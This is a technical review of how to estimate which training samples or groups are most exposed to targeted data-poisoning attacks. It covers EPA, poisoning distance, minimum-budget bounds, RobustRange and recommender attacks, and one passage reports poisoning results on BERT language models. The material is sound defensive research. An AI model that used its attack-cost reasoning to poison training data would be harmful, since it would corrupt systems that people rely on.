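Research on *selective classification*, in which a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, helps to explain this. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, compare a model's final label for an input with the labels it gave earlier in training. They reject the input if the labels disagree too much late in training. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) develops this approach and notes that a finished model can be overconfident in regions where its predictions were still changing during training. The finished model's confidence reflects only the end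 of training, and a network that has trained for long enough is confident about nearly everything.

Like DPS, the method of Rabanser and colleagues works without the correct label. Unlike both of Xu and colleagues' scores, it gives more weight to late disagreement, which seems sensible because almost any network makes mistakes in its first few epochs. It is an open question whether late disagreement would also be a better guide to poisoning.

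An older experiment suggests that low final confidence is a warning sign, which the comparison above couldn't test because it included only images with very high confidence. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 planes that their network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poisoned frogs against each. Their attacks succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen planes. The researchers reasoned that such images lie far from the rest of their class, so their labels are easier to flip. With only 50 targets, the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a defender who has only the finished model could reasonably protect samples with low confidence, as long as they don't assume that the others are safe.

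### Targets the clean model already gets wrong

A clean model already misclassifies some low-EPA images, and including them could make the attack look stronger than it is. If the clean model classifies a plane as a bird, an attacker who wants the label "bird" succeeds without poisoning any data.

The main comparison included images that clean models often misclassified. Its 72,000 attacks cover every selected image and every poison class, including the car with an EPA of 0.0275, which clean models almost always misclassified. Xu and colleagues removed such cases only for a later analysis of individual poison classes. They excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and poison class because at least one clean run had ended by assigning the image to that class.

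However, attempts that would have succeeded without poisoning cannot explain the gap. A trained model gives each image one label, so at most one of the nine poison classes can match the label an image already gets. Even if clean models misclassified every low-EPA plane, only one attempt in nine would succeed without poisoning, and the others would still have to succeed about 93% of the time for the total to reach 93.83%.

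This calculation also doesn't resolve a problem with images that a clean model already misclassifies. The attacker has no correct prediction to overturn, and moving such an image from one wrong class to another may be easier. The main comparison is therefore partly between images the model gets right and images it gets wrong, which a defender can tell apart without EPA.

A second experiment avoids the problem. Xu and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class. They calculated EPA from the model's confidence in the correct label during training, and used only targets that every clean run classified correctly at the end. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones. The rates for bullseye polytope were 49.8% and 94.7%. EPA therefore separates easier targets from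 harder ones even when the finished model classifies all of them correctly. This is the best evidence for using EPA to choose a protected set, although it comes from retraining a single layer, which is easier to poison than a whole network.

### How well the scores rank ordinary samples

Most of these experiments compare samples at the two ends of the scale. A defender also has to rank the samples in between, and the scores are much less reliable there. Xu and colleagues attacked 200 randomly chosen planes and calculated the correlation between each score and the attack success rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that the success rate fell in a straight line as the score rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

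| Attack | EPA | DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | −0.144 | −0.095 |
| Bullseye polytope | −0.511 | −0.390 |

The squared correlations show that a straight-line relationship with EPA accounts for about 26% of the variation in success with bullseye polytope and only 2% with gradient matching. The correlation between DPS and success with gradient matching is so close to zero that, with 200 samples, it could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues describe both scores as consistently correlated with success and call DPS a reliable substitute for EPA. The direction is consistent, but a ranking that explains 2% of the variation helps little in deciding which of two ordinary planes to protect.

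Part of the reason may be that gradient matching is so effective at a budget of 1%. If most attacks always succeed, any score has little variation to predict. The correlations might be stronger with less poison, as the experiment on dogs suggests. EPA also gives an image the same score whichever label the attacker wants, although success depends on the poison class. Xu and colleagues have other scores that take the poison class into account.

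The high overall success rate also limits what a protected set can cover. Gradient matching always succeeded in 58.67% of the combinations of plane and poison class. If a defender protects the 5% of planes with the lowest EPA, those planes can account for at most five of those percentage points, so nearly all of these combinations remain unprotected. Against an attacker with a budget of 1%, EPA is better at finding the few samples that are hard to poison than at finding all the easy ones, though almost half of the attacks succeeded even on the hardest planes.

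Xu and colleagues recommend that people who evaluate attacks report success on the highest-EPA samples, since an average over random targets makes an attack look stronger than it is against difficult ones. EPA becomes more useful to a defender as filtering or control over data sources reduces the amount of poison an attacker can get into the training set.

EPA failed outright on Tiny ImageNet. In both versions of the paper, Xu and colleagues chose targets from the same class, used the same two poison classes, and allowed the attacker to poison 0.05% of the training set. The results point in opposite directions:

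| Attack and poison class | 2025: high EPA | 2025: low EPA | 2026: high EPA | 2026: low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, first class | 18.8% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Gradient matching, second class | 53.1% | 100% | 78.1% | 53.1% |
| Bullseye polytope, first class | 3.1% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 34.4% |
| Bullseye polytope, second class | 34.4% | 78.1% | 59.4% | 75.0% |

In 2025, low-EPA images were easier to poison in all four tests, and Xu and colleagues took this as confirmation. In the revision, low-EPA images were harder to poison in three of the four tests. The revision also tested images with a medium EPA, which were the easiest to poison with gradient matching.

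Xu and colleagues now think EPA fails on this dataset because the network is underfitted, meaning it hasn't learned the training data well. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so predictions during training are noisy. Another reason may be that the attacker needs an image to end up in one particular class, and a prediction that keeps changing among 200 classes doesn't by itself make that easy.

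Neither explanation accounts for the positive result in 2025. That test used only four images per group, so the choice of images may have determined the result. A defender whose data look more like Tiny ImageNet than CIFAR-10, with many classes and few examples of each, has no good reason to rely on EPA before testing it by attacking some of their own samples.

### If the "clean" data is already poisoned

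Both scores rely on the defender training on clean data. If an attacker has already poisoned the data, the target's score will be wrong, but the scores of almost all other samples will be about right, because targeted poison hardly affects their predictions.

Huang and colleagues tracked how networks classified one target, a photograph of a bird, during training, with "dog" as the poison class. They trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with a poison budget of 0.5% and 72 with a budget of 5%. Accuracy on the training data and on ordinary validation images followed the same course in all three groups, but the loss on the bird photograph differed. On clean data, the networks became steadily more certain that it was a bird. With 5% poison, nearly all of them moved towards "dog" and stayed there. With 0.5%, they hovered around the boundary between the two classes for the rest of training.

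With 0.5% poison, the predictions would have kept switching between "bird" and "dog", and both EPA and DPS would have been low. The defender would have correctly flagged the bird as exposed, but would not have learned that an attack was already under way. With 5% poison, most of the predictions would have been "dog". EPA would have been close to zero, which is again a warning, but DPS would have been high, and the defender would have concluded from it that the bird was safe.

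This is the same situation as photograph C, except that an attacker caused it. Steady misclassification is rare in clean data, but a strong targeted attack is designed to produce it. DPS is also meant for inputs whose correct label the defender doesn't know, so the defender can't easily tell that the steady answer is wrong.

It is hard to be sure that data is clean, and Han and colleagues argue that a large dataset presumed clean probably contains some poison. EPA needs far more clean data than the small reference sets tested by Zeng and colleagues, because the defender has to train whole networks on it. A single poison could spoil those reference sets. In EPA, it would probably distort the scores of only a few samples, but those are the samples that matter.

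An organisation with an older, vetted dataset can calculate the scores on that dataset and recalculate them whenever it adds new material. Xu and colleagues suggest recalculating EPA periodically for high-stakes samples and looking for predictions that became unstable after a routine update. If one sample's EPA fell sharply while overall accuracy stayed the same, that would be a good reason to examine the new data.

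### Why some groups are easier to poison than others

EPA measures how a model classifies a sample and captures little about the data around it. Research on attacks against whole groups suggests that this data matters a great deal. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks meant to make a model misclassify at least half of some subpopulation, such as women in clerical jobs. They measured difficulty as the smallest number of poisons that achieved this in their attacks, divided by the size of the clean training set. All their models were two-class linear classifiers.

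They generated 1,430 artificial two-dimensional datasets, varying the distance between the classes and the share of labels assigned at random, and divided each dataset into clusters. They attacked 12,317 clusters, leaving out the 9,591 that the clean model already misclassified often enough to satisfy the attacker.

When the classes overlapped, the properties of the whole dataset mattered most, and nearly every group was easy to poison. In one such dataset, the group shown that was hardest to poison needed poison equal to only 3.5% of the training set. A clean model does poorly on data like this, and many points are so close to the boundary that a small shift changes their labels. When the classes were well separated, groups differed much more. The groups shown from one well-separated dataset needed from just over 5% to just under 36%.

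This gives a defender a rough idea of when ranking is worthwhile. If a simple model performs badly overall, most groups are exposed and a ranking will not separate them well. Ranking is more useful when the model is accurate but some groups are still exposed. The small gap that Xu and colleagues found for cats and dogs, the classes with the lowest accuracy, fits this pattern.

Among well-separated datasets, Rose and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which groups were easy to poison. The clean model's accuracy on the group did not, and neither did its loss on the group or the group's size. One measure did correlate strongly with difficulty, the *model loss difference*:

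$$\Delta(P) = \min_{h \in H_P} L(h; D_c) - L(h_c; D_c)$$

Here $P$ is the group, $D_c$ is the clean training data, $h_c$ is the clean model, $H_P$ is the set of models that misclassify at least half of $P$, and $L$ is the loss. The difference is therefore the minimum amount by which a model's overall fit must worsen for it to get this group wrong. Rose and colleagues estimated it from a collection of candidate models because they couldn't search all possible ones.

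If a group lies at the edge of the data, the boundary can move across it without affecting much else, and the loss difference is small. If other points of the same class surround the group, a boundary that misclassifies the group must misclassify many of them too. Training on those points pulls the boundary back, so the attacker needs more poison. Rose and colleagues show two groups of similar size, at about the same distance from the boundary, that the clean model classified perfectly. Attacking one took half as much poison as attacking the other.

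Rose and colleagues also tested the measure on real data, the Adult dataset of US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They attacked 2,736 groups defined by characteristics such as occupation, education and sex. Again the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty, while accuracy, loss on the group and group size did not.

They had less success finding a description that a person could use without calculating anything. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, a group was easier to poison if more people with the same characteristics had the opposite label. But groups with similar shares of such people still varied widely in how much poison they required. For example, two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in their relationship status. Attacking the group recorded as "not in family"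 took poison equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100 records, while the group recorded as "unmarried" took 2%, or about 310. A defender probably could not have guessed this difference from the descriptions.

These findings may explain some of what EPA misses. A sample can be easy to classify and still be easy to poison if little other data holds the boundary in place around it. The comparison is limited because accuracy on a group at the end of training is a cruder measure than EPA, and linear models are much simpler than deep networks. But samples that are easy to classify are clearly not always hard to poison. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) even reports the opposite pattern in recommender systems, where attacks are more likely to affect users whose behaviour the system already fits well.

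A neural network's design also affects which groups are exposed. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. They flipped the labels of training examples from one group at a time and measured how far accuracy on that group fell. With two poisoned examples for every clean one in the group, the average fall was larger for the largest models than for the smallest, by 89% on the census data, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. The researchers attribute this to large models' greater capacity to memorise small parts of the data, which lets the boundary bend around one group without disturbing the rest.

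Group size mattered in these experiments, unlike in those of Rose and colleagues. The smallest groups were very hard to poison, and their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the comments and 9 on the photographs. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues set the amount of poison in proportion to the group, so attacks on large groups used far more poison in total, whereas Rose and colleagues measured how much poison each group needed.

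The choice of model made the most difference for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhism, poisoning reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points with BERT Tiny, a small language model, and by 82 points with the larger BERT Medium. A ranking made with the small model could have put this group among the safest, so a defender who scores samples on a small model to save time should check the results on the model they plan to deploy.

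## Estimating how much poison each target would need

EPA gives a photograph the same score whichever wrong label the attacker wants, but some labels are much easier to induce than others. When Xu and colleagues attacked photographs of ships, they succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest poison class and 93% with the easiest. For birds, the rates were 60% and 84%.

Knowing which wrong labels are easy to induce is useful when some mistakes are more harmful than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive into traffic, whereas one that mistakes it for a "give way" sign will probably slow down. The defender can then concentrate on the samples at risk of a dangerous mistake. In a two-class problem such as loan approval, each sample has only one wrong label, so the defender mainly wants to know how much poison it would take to induce it.

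### One step on the clean model's weights

An attacker has to change the model's weights, so Xu and colleagues reason that a target is easy to poison if a small change makes the model assign it the poison class. Ideally they would find the nearest set of weights that does this. But a network can have millions of weights, which makes it impractical to search in every direction, so they search in only one direction.

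To choose the direction, they treat the target as a training example with the poison class as its label, and calculate the gradient it would produce. They then take a single step in that direction and measure how large it has to be before the model gives the target the poison class. They call this size the *poisoning distance*:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t; w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}, \qquad g = \nabla_w \, \ell\big((x_t, y_p), w_c\big)$$

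Here $w_c$ is the clean model's weights, $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $f(x_t; w)$ is the label that a model with weights $w$ gives the target. A binary search finds $\delta$:

1. Try a step of size 1. If the target doesn't get the poison class, keep doubling the step until it does.
2. Take the smallest step that has worked and the largest that has failed (zero, if none has failed yet), and try the step halfway between them.
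3. Repeat until the two are within 0.0001 of each other, and return the one that worked.

Suppose the true value is 0.119. Steps of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 all work, but 0.0625 fails, so the true value lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. After 15 trials in total, the search has narrowed the range to a width of less than 0.0001.

The search assumes that if one step works, every larger step works too. In a neural network, the label could change to the poison class, then to another class, and then back as the step grows. The search might then return a step that works but isn't the smallest.

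Poisoning distance is quick to calculate. On one clean model, Xu and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds to find the distances from a CIFAR-10 image to all nine wrong labels, so the 10,000-image test set would take under four hours. They average the results over eight models. By comparison, training a network from scratch for the gradient-matching experiments took up to an hour and 40 minutes. The distance calculation also requires only the finished model's weights, so someone who has downloaded a model can check their own data without the training set.

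The single step is a proxy for an attack. A real attacker can't edit the weights and has to change them through the training data. During training, tens of thousands of clean examples also pull the weights back, and the poison's effect has to last until training ends. The calculation doesn't account for this. It also doesn't check whether the step changes the labels of other images, which a targeted attack is supposed to leave alone.

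The name "distance" is also slightly misleading. The weights move by $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, so two targets with the same $\delta$ may require the weights to move different distances.

Xu and colleagues tested the poisoning distance $\delta$ on the results of their gradient-matching attacks. For each of 1,000 images, they compared all 36 pairs of poison classes. On average, the class with the higher attack success rate had the smaller $\delta$, and the difference in $\delta$ grew with the difference in success rates. These averages don't show how often $\delta$ would rank a given pair correctly. The 36,000 comparisons also seem to include cases in which a clean model already gave the image the poison class. In those cases $\delta$ is close to zero and the attack needs no poison, so including them makes $\delta$ look more accurate than it is.

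Gradient matching is the attack most similar to $\delta$, because its poisons imitate the gradient of the mislabelled target. It is unclear whether $\delta$ would predict the success of bullseye polytope equally well.

### A minimum poison budget

Poisoning distance does not measure how many examples an attacker would have to corrupt. Xu and colleagues estimate that number with a theorem about reaching a particular set of weights. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) studies how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at weights the attacker has chosen, $w_p$.

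Training settles when the average gradient is zero. At $w_p$, the clean data usually produces a gradient that would move the weights away, and the poison has to cancel it:

$$g(D_c) + \varepsilon \, g(D_p) = 0$$

Here $g(D_c)$ and $g(D_p)$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned data at $w_p$, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Lu and colleagues call the weights $w_p$ *poisoning reachable* if some choice of poison satisfies this equation.

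The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is found by taking the inner product of each gradient with $w_p$, which means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the results. Each poison can offset only a limited amount of the clean data's total. If the model fits the poison very well, the poison produces almost no gradient. If the model misclassifies it, its gradient can add to the clean data's total instead. The most useful poison is between these two cases, and with two classes and the standard loss it can offset about 0.28.

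For $c$ classes, the result is that $w_p$ is reachable only if

$$\varepsilon \;\geq\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p, g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0\right\}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. $W$ is Lambert's W function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$, and it gives the most that one poison can offset. With ten classes this is about 1.10.

Xu and colleagues print the denominator as $W(c - 1/e)$, which appears to be a mistake. With two classes, the original formula correctly gives $W(1/e)$, or 0.28, but theirs gives 0.76. With ten classes, theirs gives 1.72 instead of 1.10. If they also used it in their calculations, the correct values of $\tau$ are about 56% higher than the ones they report. The order of the targets would stay the same, because the number of classes is the same for every target.

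For linear models with two classes, Lu and colleagues proved that $\tau$ is essentially an exact threshold if there are no restrictions on the poison the attacker can use. With more than two classes, or with a neural network, they proved only that less poison than $\tau$ is not enough to reach $w_p$. Their extension to neural networks uses the weights of the final layer, while Xu and colleagues' formula is written for all the weights. If Xu and colleagues used all the weights to calculate their values, the proof doesn't strictly cover those values.

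A more serious limitation is that $\tau$ applies to one exact set of weights. Xu and colleagues use the weights that result from the single step of size $\delta$. An attacker can use any weights that classify the target as the poison class, and some of these may take less poison to reach.

The amount of poison an attacker needs can depend heavily on which weights they target, even when the predictions are the same. Lu and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on three points. Doubling all its weights made the model more confident but didn't change any of its predictions. An attacker would need no poison to get the original weights, but would have to add 67% as much poison as there was clean data to get the doubled weights.

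The same limitation appears in their larger experiments, which tested indiscriminate attacks. On CIFAR-10, they chose weights that reduced a network's accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, and calculated that an attacker would need 129% as much poison as clean data to reach them. They used the two-class value of $W$ because it predicted their results better, although it isn't a proven minimum for ten classes. The ten-class value gives about 33%. Yet adding only 3% poison reduced accuracy by 13.7 points. The attacker couldn't reach the chosen weights with that little poison, but reached others that caused most of the same loss in accuracy.

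### Results for ten classes

Xu and colleagues compared both measures with the results of their gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10. For each true class, the table shows the poison classes with the lowest and highest average success rates. Each average covers up to 100 images, half with high EPA and half with low EPA, and excludes cases where a clean model already predicted the poison class.

| True class | Hardest: success | Hardest: $\delta$ | Hardest: $\tau$ | Easiest: success | Easiest: $\delta$ | Easiest: $\tau$ |
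|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% | 0.119 | 0.237% | 74% | 0.105 | 0.190% |
| Car | 83% | 0.124 | 0.171% | 90% | 0.112 | 0.097% |
| Bird | 60% | 0.114 | 0.237% | 84% | 0.097 | 0.140% |
| Cat | 92% | 0.093 | 0.049% | 99% | 0.095 | 0.043% |
| Deer | 86% | 0.123 | 0.221% | 99% | 0.092 | 0.117% |
| Dog | 91% | 0.115 | 0.095% | 98% | 0.102 | 0.246% |
| Frog | 83% | 0.137 | 0.197% | 98% | 0.112 | 0.158% |
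| Horse | 69% | 0.106 | 0.081% | 87% | 0.137 | 0.123% |
| Ship | 67% | 0.119 | 0.336% | 93% | 0.085 | 0.232% |
| Truck | 80% | 0.125 | 0.130% | 95% | 0.106 | 0.058% |

The harder poison class should have the larger $\delta$ and $\tau$. Each measure gets this right for eight of the ten true classes, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 18. Poisoning distance ($\delta$) is wrong for cats and horses, and $\tau$ is wrong for dogs and horses. Xu and colleagues point out that the two poison classes have similar success rates for cats and for dogs, which makes them hard to tell apart. That doesn't explain the errors for horses, where the rates are 69% and 87%.

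Images also vary widely around these averages. The standard deviation of $\delta$ is between 0.026 and 0.048, which is usually more than the gap between the two poison classes. For $\tau$, the standard deviation is larger than the average in all 20 cases. For cars with their hardest poison class, for instance, the average is 0.171% and the standard deviation is 0.617%. Since $\tau$ can't be negative, most images must have low values and a few must have very high ones. For planes, the gap between 0.237% and 0.190% may well be due to chance.

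A defender can more safely use $\delta$ to compare the wrong labels for one image than to compare images from different true classes. The hardest poison class has a similar distance for planes (0.119) and deer (0.123), but the attack succeeded 57% of the time on the planes and 86% on the deer.

The average values of $\tau$ range from about 0.04% to 0.34%, or roughly 20 to 170 images out of 50,000, which is less than the attacker's budget of 1%, or 500 images, in Xu and colleagues' experiments. A minimum below the attacker's budget doesn't rule out an attack, so these averages help to rank targets but don't show that any of them is safe. Correcting the denominator would raise the highest average to only about 0.53%, still below the budget. Some individual images probably have values above 1%, but even then the attacker might be able to reach other weights with less poison.

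Both measures may still be useful alongside EPA. Xu and colleagues took images with similar EPA and divided them into ten groups by $\delta$, by $\tau$ or by EPA. Success rates varied more between the groups based on $\delta$ or $\tau$ than between those based on EPA. A defender could therefore use EPA to list exposed images, then calculate $\delta$ to see which wrong labels are most likely for each. Calculating $\tau$ for all nine wrong labels takes about 30 seconds per image, so it makes more sense for a short list.

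### Counting label changes

For a linear classifier, the minimum amount of poison can be defined exactly, at least when the attacker can only change labels. Gupta and colleagues, who found the handwritten 0 that two changed labels could turn into a 4, assume that the attacker knows the model will be linear but not how the defender will train it. Linear models still perform competitively in malware detection and recommendation, as Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* Amazon's SageMaker service also trains them on tabular data and on top of ready-made feature extractors for images.

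Gupta and colleagues define a target's *robustness*, $r$, as the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the target the poison class. This equals the smallest number of original labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving the target the poison class, because the attacker can change exactly those labels.

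Take a bank that has eight past applicants with credit scores from 1 to 9:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

With only one feature, a linear classifier is a cut-off score with "approve" on one side and "reject" on the other. A new applicant with a score of 2.5 wants to be approved. If the cut-off is just below 2.5, the classifier misclassifies only the applicants with scores of 3 and 4. No other cut-off does better, so $r = 2$.

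The answer is easy to see here, but with many features and examples it is hard to find. Gupta and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method would also solve the *vertex cover* problem, for which nobody knows one. Imagine a road network in which a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera at one end or both ends of every road. The proof turns this into a poisoning problem:

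- Each junction becomes a training example labelled −1, with one feature of its own.
- Each road becomes a training example labelled +1. It has the features of its two junctions and one extra feature.
- The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it −1.

The attacker gets that label only if the extra feature counts towards −1. A road can then keep its +1 label only if at least one of its junctions counts towards +1, which requires the attacker to change that junction's label. Changing the road's label instead never takes fewer changes than changing the label of one of its junctions. The smallest number of label changes therefore equals the smallest number of cameras, which is two for three roads forming a triangle.

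The published proof sketch has a small gap. The argument works if the classifier's boundary passes through the origin, but the paper also lets the classifier add a constant, $b$, to its score. With a suitable constant, a classifier can fit the triangle and label the target −1 without any label changes. Adding enough copies of an all-zero example labelled +1 closes the gap, so the result still holds.

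For small datasets, a solver can find $r$ exactly. Gupta and colleagues write the problem as a *mixed-integer program*, so called because some of its variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. With labels of +1 and −1, it is

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,z} \; \sum_{i} z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} y_p\,(w \cdot x_t + b) \geq \gamma \\ y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq \gamma - M z_i \\ y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \leq -\gamma + M(1 - z_i) \end{cases}$$

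The last two lines apply to every training example $i$. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker changes the example's label and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is a tiny positive number, and $M$ is a large one (1,000 in the paper). The first line requires the classifier to assign the target to the poison class. If $z_i = 0$, the second line requires the classifier to predict the example's original label, and $M$ makes the third line irrelevant. If $z_i = 1$, $M$ makes the second line irrelevant, and the third requires the classifier to predict a different label from the original.

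### Bounding the number from both sides

The solver becomes too slow on large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues built RobustRange, a tool that finds lower and upper bounds on $r$. For the lower bound, it randomly divides the training set into parts, solves the mixed-integer program for each, and adds up the results. The sum can't exceed $r$, because the best classifier for the whole dataset makes at least as many errors on each part as that part's own best classifier does.

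The eight applicants show how much the division matters:

| How the scores are divided | Changes needed in each part | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 6, 8} and {2, 4, 7, 9} | 1, 1 | 2 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {6, 7} and {8, 9} | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the second division, the part with scores 3 and 4 needs no changes because a classifier can approve everyone *below* a cut-off of 2.75. That rule would be absurd for the whole dataset, but it fits those two applicants and the target, so the bound of zero is correct but useless.

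This happens more easily when there are many features. If a part has fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, and the part adds nothing to the bound. RobustRange used between 20 and 1,000 parts. One dataset of film reviews had 6,920 examples with 768 features each, so even with 20 parts, each part had only 346 examples, and the lower bound was zero.

For the upper bound, RobustRange adds copies of the target to the training set, labelled with the poison class. It adds one more copy than there are original examples, so that training strongly favours giving the target that label. It then trains a linear classifier and counts how many of the original examples the classifier gets wrong. Changing those labels is one way to satisfy the definition, so $r$ can't be higher than this count. RobustRange trains ten classifiers and keeps the lowest count. For the applicant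 with a score of 2.5, a classifier with a cut-off just below 2.5 would give the correct answer of two, while one that approved everybody would give four.

Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on 15 datasets. On average, the upper bound took less than two minutes per target and the lower bound less than four. To check the upper bound, they changed the labels it identified, retrained a classifier, and recorded how often the target received the label they wanted. The table shows seven of the datasets, with averages over all the targets:

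| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as a share of the data | Wanted label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essays (768 features) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing (pullover or shirt) | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
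| Tweets (300 features) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 100% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The lower and upper bounds are far apart. In 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was less than one label. Some targets had higher lower bounds. In the census data, the lower bound was zero for most targets but above 500 for 5% of them.

Attacks often failed even when the upper bound was low. In the five datasets where it was about 4% of the data or less, retraining gave the attacker's intended label only 17–55% of the time. The handwritten 0 comes from one of these datasets, and both of the training examples in question were also 0s. If the attacker relabels them as 4s, some linear classifier fits all the labels and classifies the target as a 4. But many classifiers may fit the same labels, and the one that training produces may still classify the target as a 0. On that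 dataset, an attacker who followed RobustRange's suggestions would fail about five times out of six.

The definition can also overstate how much an attacker has to do. It requires a classifier to fit every label, while real training tolerates some errors, so it counts errors that a linear model would make anyway. If the best linear model gets 20% of the clean training labels wrong, $r$ is at least 20% of the training set, even for a target that the model already misclassifies.

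A comparison with an earlier method, IP-Relabel, suggests that the difference is large. IP-Relabel has access to the victim's model and loss, and uses estimates of each training example's influence on the target to choose which labels to change. On the film reviews represented with 300 features, it changed an average of 67 labels, compared with 1,758 for RobustRange, and retraining gave the wanted label 61% of the time. But it often found no answer, and it found one for every target in only two of the 15 datasets. When Gupta and colleagues counted each failure as if it required changing the whole training set, RobustRange had the lower average on eight datasets. When only the targets for which IP-Relabel found an answer are counted, IP-Relabel had the lower average on ten.

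Gupta and colleagues filtered the data by using each example's nearest neighbours to clean up labels. Surprisingly, this reduced average robustness on 13 of 15 datasets and raised it on the other two. They suggest that robustness may not follow the pattern of nearest neighbours. Another possible reason is that the filter removed ordinary label errors, which count towards robustness even though they don't protect the target. A fall in $r$ after cleaning doesn't prove that the data has become easier to poison.

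RobustRange may be more useful for choosing which labels to inspect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a person who disputes a model's decision could ask for the smallest set of labels that might have produced it, and check those labels for mistakes. A bank could do the same for applications in its protected set, although an attacker could choose a different set of labels with the same effect.

### What the numbers prove

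None of these measures gives a minimum that holds for every way of poisoning the target:

| Measure | What it proves | What a defender has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning distance, $\delta$ | One particular change to the weights gives the target the poison class | Poison that produces a similar change is easier to make when the step is smaller |
| Minimum budget, $\tau$ | Training can't settle at one particular set of weights with less poison | The attacker needs those weights, and training settles completely |
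| RobustRange, upper bound | After this many label changes, some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the target the poison class | The defender's training will find such a classifier |
| RobustRange, lower bound | With fewer label changes, no linear classifier can do this | The defender's classifier will fit every training label |

The lower bound from RobustRange rests on an assumption that is unrealistic for most of the 15 datasets, even though it looks more like a guarantee than the other estimates do. If the trained model makes even a few errors on its training data, the attacker may succeed with fewer changes than the bound. A certificate for a voting ensemble avoids this problem because it applies to the procedure that makes the prediction.

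Suya and colleagues describe a more general idea, the *lethal dose conjecture*. Suppose the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a target correctly. The conjecture is that with a training set of size $N$, the target can withstand a number of poisons roughly proportional to $N/n$. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the training set had 50,000 examples, a target could withstand about 500 poisons if the learner needed 100 examples, but only 10 if it needed 5,000. Unusual inputs, which a model needs a lot of data to learn, would be the most exposed. Suya and colleagues note that $n$ is usually unknown and hard to determine, so a defender can't yet use the conjecture to calculate how many poisons a particular target can withstand.

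## Giving exposed users stronger protection during training

A defender can also use exposure estimates during training. In a recommender system, the defender can score every user's exposure as training goes on and adjust their protection, giving more to users who are more exposed.

### How fake accounts poison a recommender

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films or restaurants, each user will like. One common method, *collaborative filtering*, relies on similarities between users. If two people have visited many of the same restaurants, the system recommends to each some places that only the other has visited. Training gives every user and every item a list of numbers, called a *vector*. In the simplest model, matrix factorisation, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds up the results. It recommends the items with the highest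 totals.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, describe how an attacker can exploit this with malicious accounts. A seller might create fake customers who interact with the seller's product and with items that real customers like. The system then learns that people who like those items also like the product. The attacker has to solve the same kind of nested problem as with images, but adjusts the fake customers' histories instead.

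Someone who poisons an image classifier usually targets a particular photograph, but a seller who poisons a recommender system may not care which customers see the product, as long as many do. Each recommendation list the attack adds the product to is a changed prediction, and the exposed users are those whose lists are easiest to change.

### One perturbation size for everyone

Fake accounts cause harm by shifting the vectors that the system learns. Adversarial training prepares the system for this by deliberately shifting the vectors during training, in the direction that makes the recommendations worst. The standard version, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), minimises

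$$L(\Theta) + \lambda L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

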